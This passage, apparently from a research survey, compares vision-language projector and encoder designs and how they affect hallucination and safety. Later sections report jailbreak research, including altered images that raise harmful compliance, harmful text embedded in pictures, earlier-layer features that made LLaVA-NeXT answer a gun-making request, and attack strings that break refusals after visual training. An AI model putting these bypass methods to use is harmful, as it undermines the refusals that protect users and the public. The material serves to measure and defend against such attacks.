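A pooling projector averages neighbouring vectors, for example in two-by-two blocks, and then applies an MLP to each average. Qwen2.5-VL has a related design, which *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes as a patch merger. It joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches before the MLP, so the MLP can still use the differences between them.

Convolutional projectors combine neighbouring patches using trained weights. The best-known example is the C-Abstractor, which Cha, Kang and colleagues introduced in *Honeybee* (2023). It has a stack of convolutional layers, followed by a pooling step that sets the number of tokens and a second convolutional stack.

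A resampler has a fixed number of trained query vectors, q₁ to q_M. It compares each query with every patch in the image and takes a weighted average:

aₘᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qₘ · Wₖfᵢ / √d)

x′ₘ = Σᵢ aₘᵢ Wᵥfᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the query vectors, and the softmax makes the weights for each query add up to 1. The Q-Former, another common design, also uses trained queries in this way. A final map converts the results into the language model's input space.

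Cross-attention layers, as in Flamingo, feed image features into the language model without adding them to its input sequence. Flamingo first compresses these features with a resampler. Developers who use cross-attention often freeze the original language model.

| Design | Visual tokens from 576 patches | What it keeps or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 576 | keeps patches separate; can preserve every number in each vector |
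| Two-layer MLP | 576 | keeps patches separate |
| Pooling, then MLP | 144 with two-by-two blocks | keeps rough position; loses differences within a block |
| C-Abstractor | any square number, such as 144 | keeps rough position; training determines which local details survive |
| Resampler or Q-Former | one per query, often 64 or 144 | tokens have no fixed place in the image; whole regions can be lost |
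| Cross-attention layers | few or none in the input sequence | text draws on image features at several depths |

Cha and colleagues show an example of a resampler losing image regions. Its queries concentrated on a man in the foreground and gave little weight to the meals, cups and people around him. The language model might then describe what is on the table without enough visual information, but a map of attention weights can't show that this happens.

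### The same design can score very differently

When researchers compare CLIP with SigLIP, both encoders are already trained. A new projector has to be trained during the experiment, so its score reflects its design, the training data and how well training has fitted it to the encoder and language model. Some projectors are also pretrained. For example, MiniGPT-4 reused a trained Q-Former and added a new linear layer, according to *Connector-S* (2025), a survey of projectors.

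Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how much the starting point matters. They began visual instruction tuning with one of three projectors: one already trained on 558,000 captioned images, one with random weights, or one that they calculated without any captions. Their method, PORTAL, finds the 512 directions along which the image features vary most and the 512 along which the backbone's word vectors vary most. It then matches the directions in order and rescales them:

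W₁ = Vₜ diag(σₜ / σₛ) Vₛᵀ

b₁ = μₜ − W₁μₛ

V holds the directions, σ the spread along each one, and μ the mean. The subscript s refers to image features and t to word vectors. This calculation gives the visual tokens roughly the same overall distribution as word vectors, but it doesn't link a picture of a cup to the word "cup".

With SigLIP and Vicuna-7B, the average score on 16 general benchmarks was 49.0 with the trained projector, 48.7 with the calculated one and 40.5 with the random one. All three models had the same MLP design and instruction tuning. With CLIP and LLaMA 3.2 1B, starting with a random projector lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The benefit of training the projector on captions therefore depends on the vision encoder and language model it connects, which may be one reason why Karamcheti and colleagues could skip that stage without losing performance.

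The starting point can even remove the difference between two designs, as in these averages for LLaMA 3.2 1B with CLIP:

| Design | Trained on captions | Random | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Linear map | 39.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 |

A study that used only random starting weights would report that the MLP is better than the linear map by 3.9 points. With calculated starting weights, the linear map is ahead by 0.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores.

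### A matched-token protocol

1. Fix the encoder, image size and language backbone.
2. Give every design the same number of visual tokens, for example 144. A linear map or MLP needs a pooling step in front of it. Also train an MLP with all 576 tokens as a reference.
3. Match the number of trainable weights. An MLP with hidden width h has about h × (1,024 + 4,096) weights in this example, which gives 21 million at LLaVA-1.5's width of 4,096. Widening it to about 19,500 would match a projector with 100 million.
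4. Use the same data and number of training steps, but tune the learning rate separately for each design and record scores at several points during training.
5. Train each design with at least three random seeds.
6. Report the hallucination and safety scores with their companions: the share of "yes" answers, the objects that captions cover, and over-refusal.

The fourth step is needed because the same amount of training may not be enough for every design. If a resampler is still improving when the run ends and the MLP has levelled off, the comparison measures how quickly they learn. The fifth step matters more here than it did for encoders, because projectors with different shapes cannot start from identical weights. Gröger and colleagues also report an average of 50.4 in one place and 51.4 in another for what appears to be the same LLaMA 3.1 8B model with a random start, so a one-point difference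 between designs may mean little.

With the reference model included, the effect of using fewer tokens can be separated from the effect of the design:

compression effect = S(pooling + MLP, 144) − S(MLP, 576)

design effect = S(new design, 144) − S(pooling + MLP, 144)

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, published enough scores to calculate both. They kept most of LLaVA-1.5's recipe, including its data, used Llama 2 as the language model, and trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices instead of updating all the weights. These are their scores on tasks that require fine visual detail, such as locating objects and reading text:

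| Projector | Visual tokens | 224 pixels | 336 pixels | 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 256, 576 or 1,024 | 53.8 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Pooling, then MLP | 144 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 64.8 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 49.3 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 42.7 | 54.1 | 52.8 |

At 336 pixels, the compression effect is −7.1 points, and the design effect is +3.7 for the C-Abstractor and −5.3 for the Q-Former. The C-Abstractor beats simple pooling only at this image size. It trails simple pooling by 4.1 points at 224 pixels and 2.2 at 448. The Q-Former is worst at all three sizes. On reasoning tasks at 336 pixels, all four designs score between 57.3 and 59.8.

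Compression also saves training time. At 448 pixels, the two training stages took 23 hours in total with the MLP and 9.4 hours with the C-Abstractor on the same hardware. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of detail to save that time if hallucination doesn't rise.

### Why the early ablations disagree

Cha and colleagues (2023) compared projectors at matched token counts in a model with Vicuna-7B and CLIP at 224 pixels. With 256 tokens, the average score on six tests of spatial understanding was 56.3 for the C-Abstractor, 52.6 for a linear map and 45.6 for a resampler. With 144 tokens, the C-Abstractor scored 53.5 and the resampler 43.9. They did not match the number of weights. At least one of the six tests also seems to have only 24 questions, since its scores are all multiples of 1/24, and the resampler with 256 tokens came first on it. But small tests alone don't explain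 the resampler's low average, because it scored 73.3 out of 200 on position questions in the MME benchmark, against 136.7 for the C-Abstractor.

*MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that no projector design was consistently better than the others. It compared average pooling, attention pooling with trained queries, and the C-Abstractor on a 1.2B language model, each with 64 or 144 tokens and 224- or 336-pixel images. More tokens and larger images improved the results. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) still describes the evidence on projectors as contradictory.

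The two results may be compatible. Cha and colleagues tested spatial understanding, where losing an object's position matters most, while McKinzie and colleagues used captioning and general questions about images. The amount of training also differed. McKinzie and colleagues could draw on about two billion image-caption pairs, and a Q-Former may need a lot of data. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the Q-Former's training loss fell more slowly than the other designs' did. They used 1.23 million training examples and point out that InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, had 130.2 million. Training a resampler and a C-Abstractor on 1, 10 and 100 million examples would show whether the gap between them closes with more data.

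Cross-attention is harder to match with other designs because it takes up very little of the input sequence. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), the Idefics2 paper, compared it with a design that puts 64 tokens from a resampler into the sequence. The cross-attention version used one token per image, so a training sequence of the same length held a different mixture of images and text. The researchers therefore plotted scores against training steps, images seen and text tokens seen. The 64-token design scored higher on all three plots when they trained the language model in each design with LoRA.

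A later overview, *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), reports that the Idefics2 resampler could reduce the number of tokens by a factor of 77, to 64, with little loss except on tasks that involve reading a lot of text. This fits the results of Gröger and colleagues, who found that training the projector on captions helped most with text and charts.

### The few results on hallucination

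All the scores so far in this section come from general benchmarks. Far fewer projector comparisons test for hallucination, and the main ones use POPE.

*Xmodel-VLM* (2024) is the closest to the protocol above. It kept CLIP, a 1.1B language model and 144 visual tokens constant while changing the projector. LDP and LDPv2 are lightweight convolutional designs.

| Projector | POPE | Science questions | GQA |
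|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85.7 | 31.6 | 59.2 |
| MLP | 86.8 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| LDP | 85.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| LDPv2 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 58.8 |

The POPE scores span 1.3 points, not much more than the variation between training runs, while the science scores span 21 points. We cannot conclude from the POPE scores that the designs are equivalent, or from the science scores that a linear map causes hallucination.

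More recent results also show small differences on POPE. *MS-Resampler* (2026) reports 87.0 for its own design in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 144 tokens. Published scores for the ordinary model, with 576 tokens, are about 86, so removing three quarters of the tokens doesn't seem to have lowered the score. Gröger and colleagues found that models with their calculated projector did at least as well on POPE as models with a projector trained on captions, in every combination of encoder and language model they tried. But as with encoders, POPE may not detect when a projector loses small objects, so questions about replaced objects would be a more demanding test.

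Other claims about projectors and hallucination rest on comparisons of released models. *SDCD* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination, reports a strong correlation between projector design and how well the method works. It contrasts LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which it says map patches to tokens one by one, with a design that mixes information across patches. However, released models differ in more than their projectors, and Qwen2.5-VL merges four patches into each token, so it doesn't fit cleanly in the one-by-one group.

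*Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) instead examines a single projector, the one in LLaVA-1.6. Some models report words in logos that contain only symbols. To test whether the projector's output carries this error, the researchers set selected numbers in LLaVA-1.6's visual tokens to zero. This kind of experiment can locate a problem in an existing projector, but showing that a different design avoids it would require retraining a model with that design.

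There is even less evidence on safety. The projector tests by McKinzie, Cha, Lin, Gröger and their respective colleagues measure general ability or, in one case, object hallucination, but not whether models comply with harmful requests. The blank-image tests suggest that token count alone can change refusals, so a safety comparison between an MLP with 576 tokens and a resampler with 64 would need to include the pooled MLP as well.

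### LLaVA-VQ and the fivefold rise in hallucination

Some models represent images with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, so that one network can read and generate images as tokens. This is vector quantisation (VQ). If zᵢ is the vector for a patch and e₁ to e_K are the entries in the codebook, the projector finds the nearest entry and passes on only that:

k(i) = argminⱼ ‖zᵢ − eⱼ‖

xᵢ = W eₖ₍ᵢ₎

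The number of tokens stays the same, but two patches with the same nearest entry become indistinguishable.

In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this into LLaVA-1.6, whose language model is Vicuna-7B. They froze the encoder and the language model, trained a new quantised projector, and called the resulting model LLaVA-VQ. As a control, they trained an ordinary two-layer MLP from scratch in its place. They trained both projectors for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captions.

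The paper states that this controlled change "inflates open-ended hallucination fivefold on the same backbone". The fivefold figure comes from comparing a CHAIR_I of 52.5% for LLaVA-VQ with 10.3% for VILA-U, a separately trained model with the same language backbone, Vicuna-7B. Both models use quantised image tokens, so quantisation can't explain the gap. To support the claim, the paper would need to compare LLaVA-VQ with the MLP control or the original LLaVA-1.6, but it gives no CHAIR score for either.

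| Model | Image tokens | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | continuous | 86.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| MLP control | continuous | 50.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| LLaVA-VQ, 65,536 entries | quantised | 49.4% | 52.5% | 31.2% | 11.1% |
| VILA-U | quantised | 61.9% | 10.3% | 35.8% | 58.5% |

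Even as a comparison with VILA-U, "fivefold" is misleading. LLaVA-VQ mentioned only 11.1% of the objects in the images, about a fifth of VILA-U's share, and fewer of its captions contained a hallucinated object. CHAIR_I rises when correct objects disappear, even if the model invents nothing new. Suppose 100 objects mentioned by VILA-U include 10.3 hallucinated ones and 89.7 correct ones. If the correct ones fall to a fifth, in line with the table, and the hallucinated ones stay the same, CHAIR_I becomes

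10.3 / (10.3 + 17.0) ≈ 38%

This estimate is rough because CHAIR_I counts repeated mentions and the last column doesn't. But it suggests that much of the gap comes from captions that mention few of the objects in the image.

A more basic problem is that the control's POPE accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, although LLaVA-1.6 reaches 86.0% with a projector of the same design. So the short training was not enough for even the continuous projector to work. LLaVA-VQ also used just 85 of its 65,536 codebook entries, which leaves at most log₂ 85 ≈ 6.4 bits of information per patch, compared with 16 if it had used them all. Besides adding quantisation, the swap also replaced the control's MLP with a linear map.

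The experiment is better evidence about the habit of answering "yes". With 16,384 entries, the quantised model said "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions and the control to 13.7%. Switching off attention in the language model's first layer cut the quantised model's rate to 14.1% and the control's to 8.7%. This suggests that quantised tokens can affect the backbone differently from continuous ones. However, the effect changed direction with 4,096 entries and was not measurable with 1,024, and Hegde and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain this. Not all quantised models do badly, either. Emu3-Chat scored 79.1% on POPE in the same tests.

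They also tried the reverse, connecting VILA-U's language model to a new continuous projector, which they trained for 2,000 steps. The share of "yes" answers rose from 81% to 99.2%. They conclude that the problem is in the language model's weights. But the same amount of training had not been enough for the MLP control, so the new projector may also have been undertrained.

A proper test of quantisation would compare a linear projector and an MLP, each with continuous and with quantised features. All four projectors would be trained until the continuous MLP again scores about 86% on POPE. To show that quantisation increases hallucination, CHAIR_I would need to be higher in both quantised models than in their continuous counterparts, without a large fall in the share of objects in the image that they mention.

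## Replacing or testing one part of a finished model

The LLaVA-VQ experiment was hard to interpret because its new projector had barely learned its task. A plug-in swap avoids this problem because it replaces only the vision encoder and keeps the finished model's trained projector and language model. But neither of these can adapt to the new encoder, so it has to produce features close to those of the old one.

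The plug-in swaps described here use adversarially trained encoders, which resist small pixel changes chosen by an attacker.

### How FARE stays close to CLIP

FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP* in 2024, starts from CLIP's weights and trains them further on images without labels. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, φ the encoder in training, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. For an image x, the loss is

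L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all images z that differ from x by at most ε at every pixel value

Each training step searches for the altered image z whose features are furthest from CLIP's original features for x, then adjusts the weights to bring z's features closer to the original ones.

A low loss guarantees two things. The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of z, so

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ ≤ √L

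and the new encoder gives ordinary images nearly the same features as CLIP does. It also follows that

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖ + ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2√L

so an attacker can't move the features far. There is one gap in the argument. The paper defines the loss on the single vector that CLIP compares with captions, while LLaVA reads the patch vectors of an earlier layer. A low loss makes it likely that these also stay close, but doesn't guarantee it.

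An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match altered images to the names of their ImageNet classes. It compares images and names by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, so training can change the lengths that LLaVA's projector depends on.

*Robust CLIP* tests both kinds of encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining LLaVA. These results are for unaltered images. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and the classification score measures the encoder's performance without LLaVA.

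| Encoder | ε in training | Classification, encoder alone | Caption score | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 73.1 | 115.5 | 84.5 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 109.9 | 80.8 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 102.4 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 98.4 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 88.3 | 72.2 |

The original CLIP had the best POPE score. At each value of ε, FARE beat TeCoA by more than 4 points, which fits the idea that a plug-in encoder has to stay close to the original. The drop in POPE F1 with the stronger FARE encoder also seems stable, at 8.2 points here and 8.6 in the 2025 *Robust-LLaVA* tests.

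### Harmful answers when someone alters the image

The same researchers then fitted LLaVA with each encoder in turn and attacked it with images altered to make it comply with harmful requests. They tested 40 requests and counted the harmful answers. FARE and TeCoA are the versions with ε = 4/255.

| Largest pixel change by the attacker | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
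| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Without an attack, the three models gave about the same number of harmful answers. The robust encoders made it harder for an altered image to override the language backbone's existing refusals, but evidently didn't make the backbone more inclined to refuse. If users attach only ordinary photographs, these results give no safety reason to install FARE, and doing so would lower the POPE score.

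Under the strongest attack, the gap between CLIP and FARE is 13 answers out of 40, or 32.5 percentage points. Its standard error is about 9 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard error doesn't include variation between attack images, and the researchers call the test preliminary because better attacks may exist.

Sim-CLIP+, introduced in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, has a different objective. It minimises

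−cos(φ(x′), φ(x))

where x′ is an altered version of x and both vectors come from the encoder in training. An encoder that gave every image the same features would also minimise this loss. To prevent that, training holds one vector fixed while adjusting the other, then reverses their roles.

This loss does not refer to the original CLIP. If the encoder rotated all its feature vectors in the same way, the loss would not change, but the old projector could no longer use them. Starting from CLIP's weights seems to have been enough to prevent this. With Sim-CLIP+, the caption score fell from 118.9 to 115.3 in a LLaVA model with Vicuna-7B and rose from 121.9 to 122.3 in one with Llama-2-13B-Chat. But in the *Robust-LLaVA* tests, a Sim-CLIP encoder lowered the caption score from 126.5 to 106.8, so compatibility may vary between versions or tests.

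These are the attack success rates for one type of altered image:

| Encoder | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 28.0% |
| FARE | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 19.3% | 15.0% |

Replacing CLIP with Sim-CLIP+ lowered the rate by 14.7 points with one backbone and 13.0 with the other, so the benefit isn't specific to Vicuna. The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret because the backbones differ in both size and safety training.

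The precision of these figures is doubtful. The test used 25 harmful requests, so a single run can only produce multiples of 4%. A rate of 34.0% must therefore be an average over runs that differ by at least 4 points, but the reported margin is only ±0.1. The researchers designed the altered images on another VLM, MiniGPT-4, rather than on the models they tested, so an attacker who could work directly against Sim-CLIP+ might succeed more often. The FARE test was more demanding in this respect because its attacks targeted each model with its own encoder.

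### When an encoder is safer because it reads less

Some attacks put the harmful part of a request into the picture, partly as text. Robust encoders lower the success rate of these attacks too, even though they are trained only on small pixel changes. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested 600 such requests, and separately counted toxic answers to 1,200 prompts paired with an image whose pixels had been altered. ViT-H and ViT-G are large robust encoders. The TextVQA scores are for unaltered images.

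| Encoder | Plugged in or retrained | TextVQA | Attack success, harmful content in picture | Toxic answers, altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | original | 44.1 | 62.4% | 503 |
| FARE | plugged in | 33.4 | 55.9% | 299 |
| Sim-CLIP | plugged in | 24.9 | 55.8% | 422 |
| robust ViT-H | retrained | 25.1 | 45.4% | 272 |
| robust ViT-G | retrained | 24.3 | 48.1% | 137 |

All four robust encoders lowered the attack success rate, but they also made the model much worse at reading, so some of the apparent safety may be a loss of ability. Poor reading can't explain the whole drop, because the model reads about as badly with Sim-CLIP as with the two larger encoders, yet its attack success rate is 8 to 10 points higher with Sim-CLIP. Testing the model on harmless instructions written into the same kind of picture would help to separate the two effects. If it also followed fewer harmless instructions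 with a robust encoder, poor reading would account for part of the drop.

Robustness to attacks doesn't extend to every kind of image problem either. Malik and colleagues added artificial fog to photographs and found that, from the mildest fog to the most severe, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with the robust ViT-G and 84% with FARE. A developer who uses FARE to protect against attacks could get a model that describes scenes in heavy fog badly.

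### Which robust models had retraining

The retrained models in *Robust-LLaVA* lost less on POPE than the plug-in ones, but their encoders were much larger than CLIP. In a June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues removed this size difference by retraining the projector and language backbone with AdvXLCLIP-L, a robust encoder with the same architecture as CLIP. POPE F1 was 83.4, compared with 86.4 for CLIP and 77.1 for FARE. Most of FARE's loss can therefore be avoided without a larger encoder.

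The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the encoders' own training also differed. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on web-scale image-caption data, while FARE was trained for two epochs on ImageNet. Plugging AdvXLCLIP-L into the original LLaVA wouldn't isolate the effect either, since its features were not designed to match CLIP's. Retraining LLaVA with FARE would be more informative.

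It is unclear whether the 2026 study already did that. It describes FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-and-play methods, but says its main comparison uses standard two-stage LLaVA training. It also reports training new 336-pixel versions of both encoders. Yet its POPE scores for Sim-CLIP are identical to those in *Robust-LLaVA* on all three versions of the test, so they may come from the older plug-in model. All the study's other robust encoders went through LLaVA training with a new projector.

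AdvXLCLIP-L could also help test whether robust encoders are safer because they are worse at reading text in images. It scores 39.0 on TextVQA, fairly close to CLIP's 42.9 in the same study. If attacks that put harmful text in images still succeeded less often with AdvXLCLIP-L than with CLIP, poor reading would be an unlikely cause.

### Reading features from another encoder layer

Researchers can also change the features a finished model receives without replacing its encoder. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, and each layer outputs vectors of the same length. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) took vectors from earlier layers than the one used in training and passed them to the unchanged projector. Developers sometimes stop a network early like this to save computation.

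In tests of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision that paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, features from some earlier layers made harmful answers more likely. In one example, a request for instructions for making a gun came with a picture of cars. LLaVA-NeXT refused with its normal features but complied with features from layer 10 or 11.

The answers were coherent, so the model hadn't just broken down. The picture contained nothing dangerous, so the change couldn't depend on recognising danger in it. Bachu and colleagues describe the cause in two ways. One is that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers. The other is that the language backbone receives features unlike those it was trained on, and its learned refusals don't carry over to them.

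The mismatch explanation fits better, because a picture of cars contains no harmful information for any layer to encode. Retraining only the projector on layer 10 would test this explanation. If the refusals came back, the earlier layer itself did not cause their loss.

Bachu and colleagues instead trained the language backbone to answer safely when given features from an earlier encoder layer, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. This lowered the attack success rate by up to 48%. The backbone can evidently learn to refuse with unfamiliar features, but ordinary safety training doesn't guarantee that it will. A plug-in swap could also weaken refusals by giving the backbone unfamiliar features, so its safety test should include harmful text paired with harmless pictures.

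### Testing the encoder alone

An encoder such as CLIP can classify images without a language backbone, by comparing its image features with text features for the class names. In the FARE experiments, classification accuracy ranked the five encoders in the same order as POPE F1. But both scores can fall when an encoder's features differ from CLIP's, even if they still record the same information, because the classification test uses CLIP's original text features and LLaVA's projector was trained on CLIP's original image features. The matching rankings therefore don't establish that encoders that recognise more cause fewer hallucinations.

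In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues allowed for drift by fitting a linear map W from a robust encoder φᵣ to CLIP before they tested classification:

minimise the average of ‖φ₀(x) − W φᵣ(x)‖² over a set of images

A linear map can undo a rotation or reordering of the numbers. If accuracy is still low afterwards, missing information is a more likely cause, though the information may be present in a form the map can't extract.

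The 2026 study used a similar test to predict which encoders would make a VLM robust. The two large encoders kept much of their accuracy under attack, but a smaller one trained only on ImageNet did not. Under the strongest attack, complete VLMs with the large encoders had average caption scores of 32.9 and 34.4, compared with 7.3 for the VLM with the small encoder. These results support using the test to predict robustness, but the researchers did not use it to predict hallucination on ordinary images.

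Altered images can also show which part has a weakness. *Robust CLIP* designed images to mislead OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and connector. On these images, LLaVA's caption score was only 25.5 with its original encoder, but 108.8 with FARE as the encoder. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues found that such images transferred poorly between models with different families of encoder, even when they shared a language model. Together, these results indicate that this weakness is mainly in the encoder, but they don't show that ordinary hallucinations start there.

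### Following one fact through the model

To find where an ordinary hallucination starts, researchers can check whether a fact is still recoverable at each stage. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. For the presence of a chair, a simple probe computes

p(chair) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · f + b)))

where f is the average of the vectors at one stage, and training sets w and b using images with known labels. Here is an invented example on POPE-style questions:

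| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| probe on the encoder's output | 95% |
| probe on the projector's output | 94% |
| probe on the backbone's last layer, before it answers | 92% |
| the model's own answer | 86% |

The largest loss in this example comes at the final step, where the backbone still has the information in 92% of cases but answers correctly in only 86%. If accuracy had already fallen to 86% at the projector, the projector would be the first component to examine.

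A probe trained to detect chairs is specialized for that one task, while the VLM has to answer any question, so some gap between their scores is normal even in a good model. A low probe score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is in a form too complex for a simple classifier to read. A high score shows that the information is available, but not that the language backbone uses it.

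In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues took LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder and compared the projector's output for an altered image with its output for the original. The cosine similarity was 0.53. Adding random noise to the altered image raised it to 0.71, and LLaVA's captions improved greatly. No weights had changed, so the error in this case came from the input to the language model, which could describe the picture once that input was closer to normal.

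### What the language model can repair

The language backbone can sometimes cope with poor features, as two models did when Lan and colleagues deleted most of the visual tokens.

Training can also help. In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues kept the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder frozen and trained the projector and backbone on altered images during instruction tuning. POPE F1 on ordinary images rose from 83.4 to 84.8. Both models used the same encoder, so the projector and backbone must have made better use of its output. But the gain is not much larger than the variation expected between training runs, and it shrank to 0.4 points when they used altered images in both training stages.

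However, the same training harmed a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Its average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. The projector and backbone apparently couldn't learn a stable way to use features that an attacker can change so much.

### Why the encoder can hold the information and still matter

Suppose a probe finds that an encoder records whether a computer mouse is in the picture, but the VLM still invents one next to a laptop. It would be natural to blame the language backbone and expect no benefit from a better encoder. That doesn't follow, as a simple model of the answer shows:

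log [p(yes) / p(no)] = a + b

Here a is the evidence from the visual tokens, and b is the backbone's lean towards "yes" because mice often appear beside laptops. These values are invented:

| Model | Visual evidence a | Lean b | p(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | −1.0 | +1.5 | 62% |
| better encoder | −2.5 | +1.5 | 27% |
| backbone with a weaker lean | −1.0 | +0.5 | 38% |

The original encoder's evidence is negative, correctly favoring "no", so a probe that reads only this evidence gets the right answer. The complete model still answers "yes" because the language model's bias toward "yes" outweighs the evidence. A better encoder corrects the mistake by supplying stronger evidence, and a different language model corrects it by having less of this bias. A probe shows the sign of the evidence, but a swap is needed to test whether changing its strength is enough to change the answer.

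However, adding good features doesn't always help. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues trained a model with both the robust ViT-G and the ordinary CLIP encoder. Under attack, its caption score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the model with ViT-G alone. The robust encoder could still supply usable features, but the attacker could mislead the model through CLIP. In the formula, *a* can have more than one source, and strong misleading evidence from one encoder can outweigh correct evidence from another.

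## Measuring how much safety comes from the language backbone

A VLM's safety score could reflect the alignment its language backbone had before visual training, the changes that visual training made to the backbone, or the model's response to an image. Testing only the finished VLM can't separate these effects.

### Running the same requests three times

The comparison needs one set of harmful requests that make sense without a picture.

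1. Send the requests to the original language model. Its attack success rate is A₀.
2. Send the same requests to the VLM with no image. The rate is A₁.
3. Send them to the VLM again, this time with an image. The rate is A₂.

Two differences follow:

weight gap = A₁ − A₀

image gap = A₂ − A₁

With no image, only the VLM's language backbone runs, so the weight gap measures the effect of changes that visual training and any later training made to the backbone's weights. The image gap measures the effect of adding an image while the weights stay the same. An extra run with a blank image splits the image gap into the effect of having any image and the effect of the image's content.

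The original model must be the exact version the developer started from. If the developer used a base model and a researcher tests the chat version, the weight gap will include refusals that the VLM's backbone never learned, not just ones it lost. All three runs should use the same chat template, system message and judge, and include harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, published numbers for the first two runs. They trained LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on LLaVA's data and tested it before and after on two sets of written requests, SorryBench and WildJailbreak. The average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%:

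weight gap = 54.4 − 10.4 = 44.0 points

On three tests with images, the VLM's rate was 96.2%. The 41.8-point difference between this and 54.4% isn't the image gap, because the image tests contain different requests. One of them, FigStep, puts the harmful request into the picture as text.

A newer study provides a proper image gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, sent the same 472 harmful requests to ten VLMs with no image and with several kinds of image. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with 9.3% of requests without an image, 14.8% with a blank one and 23.1% with a harmful one:

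image gap = 23.1 − 9.3 = 13.8 points

Of these, 5.5 points come from having any image and 8.3 from showing a harmful image instead of a blank one. This study did not test the original language models, so its results can't be used to calculate a weight gap.

### What visual training does to refusals on text

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, compared four LLaVA models with their original language models. They sent 100 harmful requests directly to each model's language part, then repeated the test with an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model comply. GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

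| Original language model | Plain requests: original → VLM | With attack strings: original → VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v0 7B | 2% → 20% | 95% → 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 2% → 6% | 98% → 98% |
| Vicuna v1.5 13B | 1% → 1% | 94% → 97% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 0% → 0% | 23% → 86% |
| Average | 1.3% → 6.8% | 77.5% → 94.8% |

The paper describes the VLMs' rates as 5.5% higher on average for plain requests and 17.3% higher with attack strings, but these figures are percentage points. A different model accounts for most of each increase. On plain requests, the four models' rates rose by a total of 22 points, 18 of them in the model built on Vicuna v0. With attack strings, they rose by a total of 69 points, 63 of them in the model built on LLaMA-2-Chat.

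After visual training, LLaMA-2-Chat showed no loss of safety on plain requests, but its refusals were much easier to break with attack strings. Strings found on the original model worked about as well on the VLM (21%) as on the original (23%). Strings found on the VLM never worked on the original, so visual training seems to have created new ways to get around the refusals.

The two 7B Vicuna models started at the same 2%, but LLaVA-1.5, the VLM built on the newer one, lost less safety. The ChatGPT conversations in its training data may have helped preserve its refusals, although other parts of the recipe also changed.

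The larger loss that Lee and colleagues found depends heavily on the test. Attack success rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which disguises many of its requests. The published average gives WildJailbreak nearly eight times as much weight as SorryBench. If the two tests counted equally, the average increase would be about 33 percentage points instead of 44.

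Harmful training examples are an unlikely cause, since Lee and colleagues removed every text or image that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. However, if the classifier also flagged harmful questions paired with refusals, the filter would have removed examples of refusal too. Training the same model on the unfiltered data would show whether this mattered.

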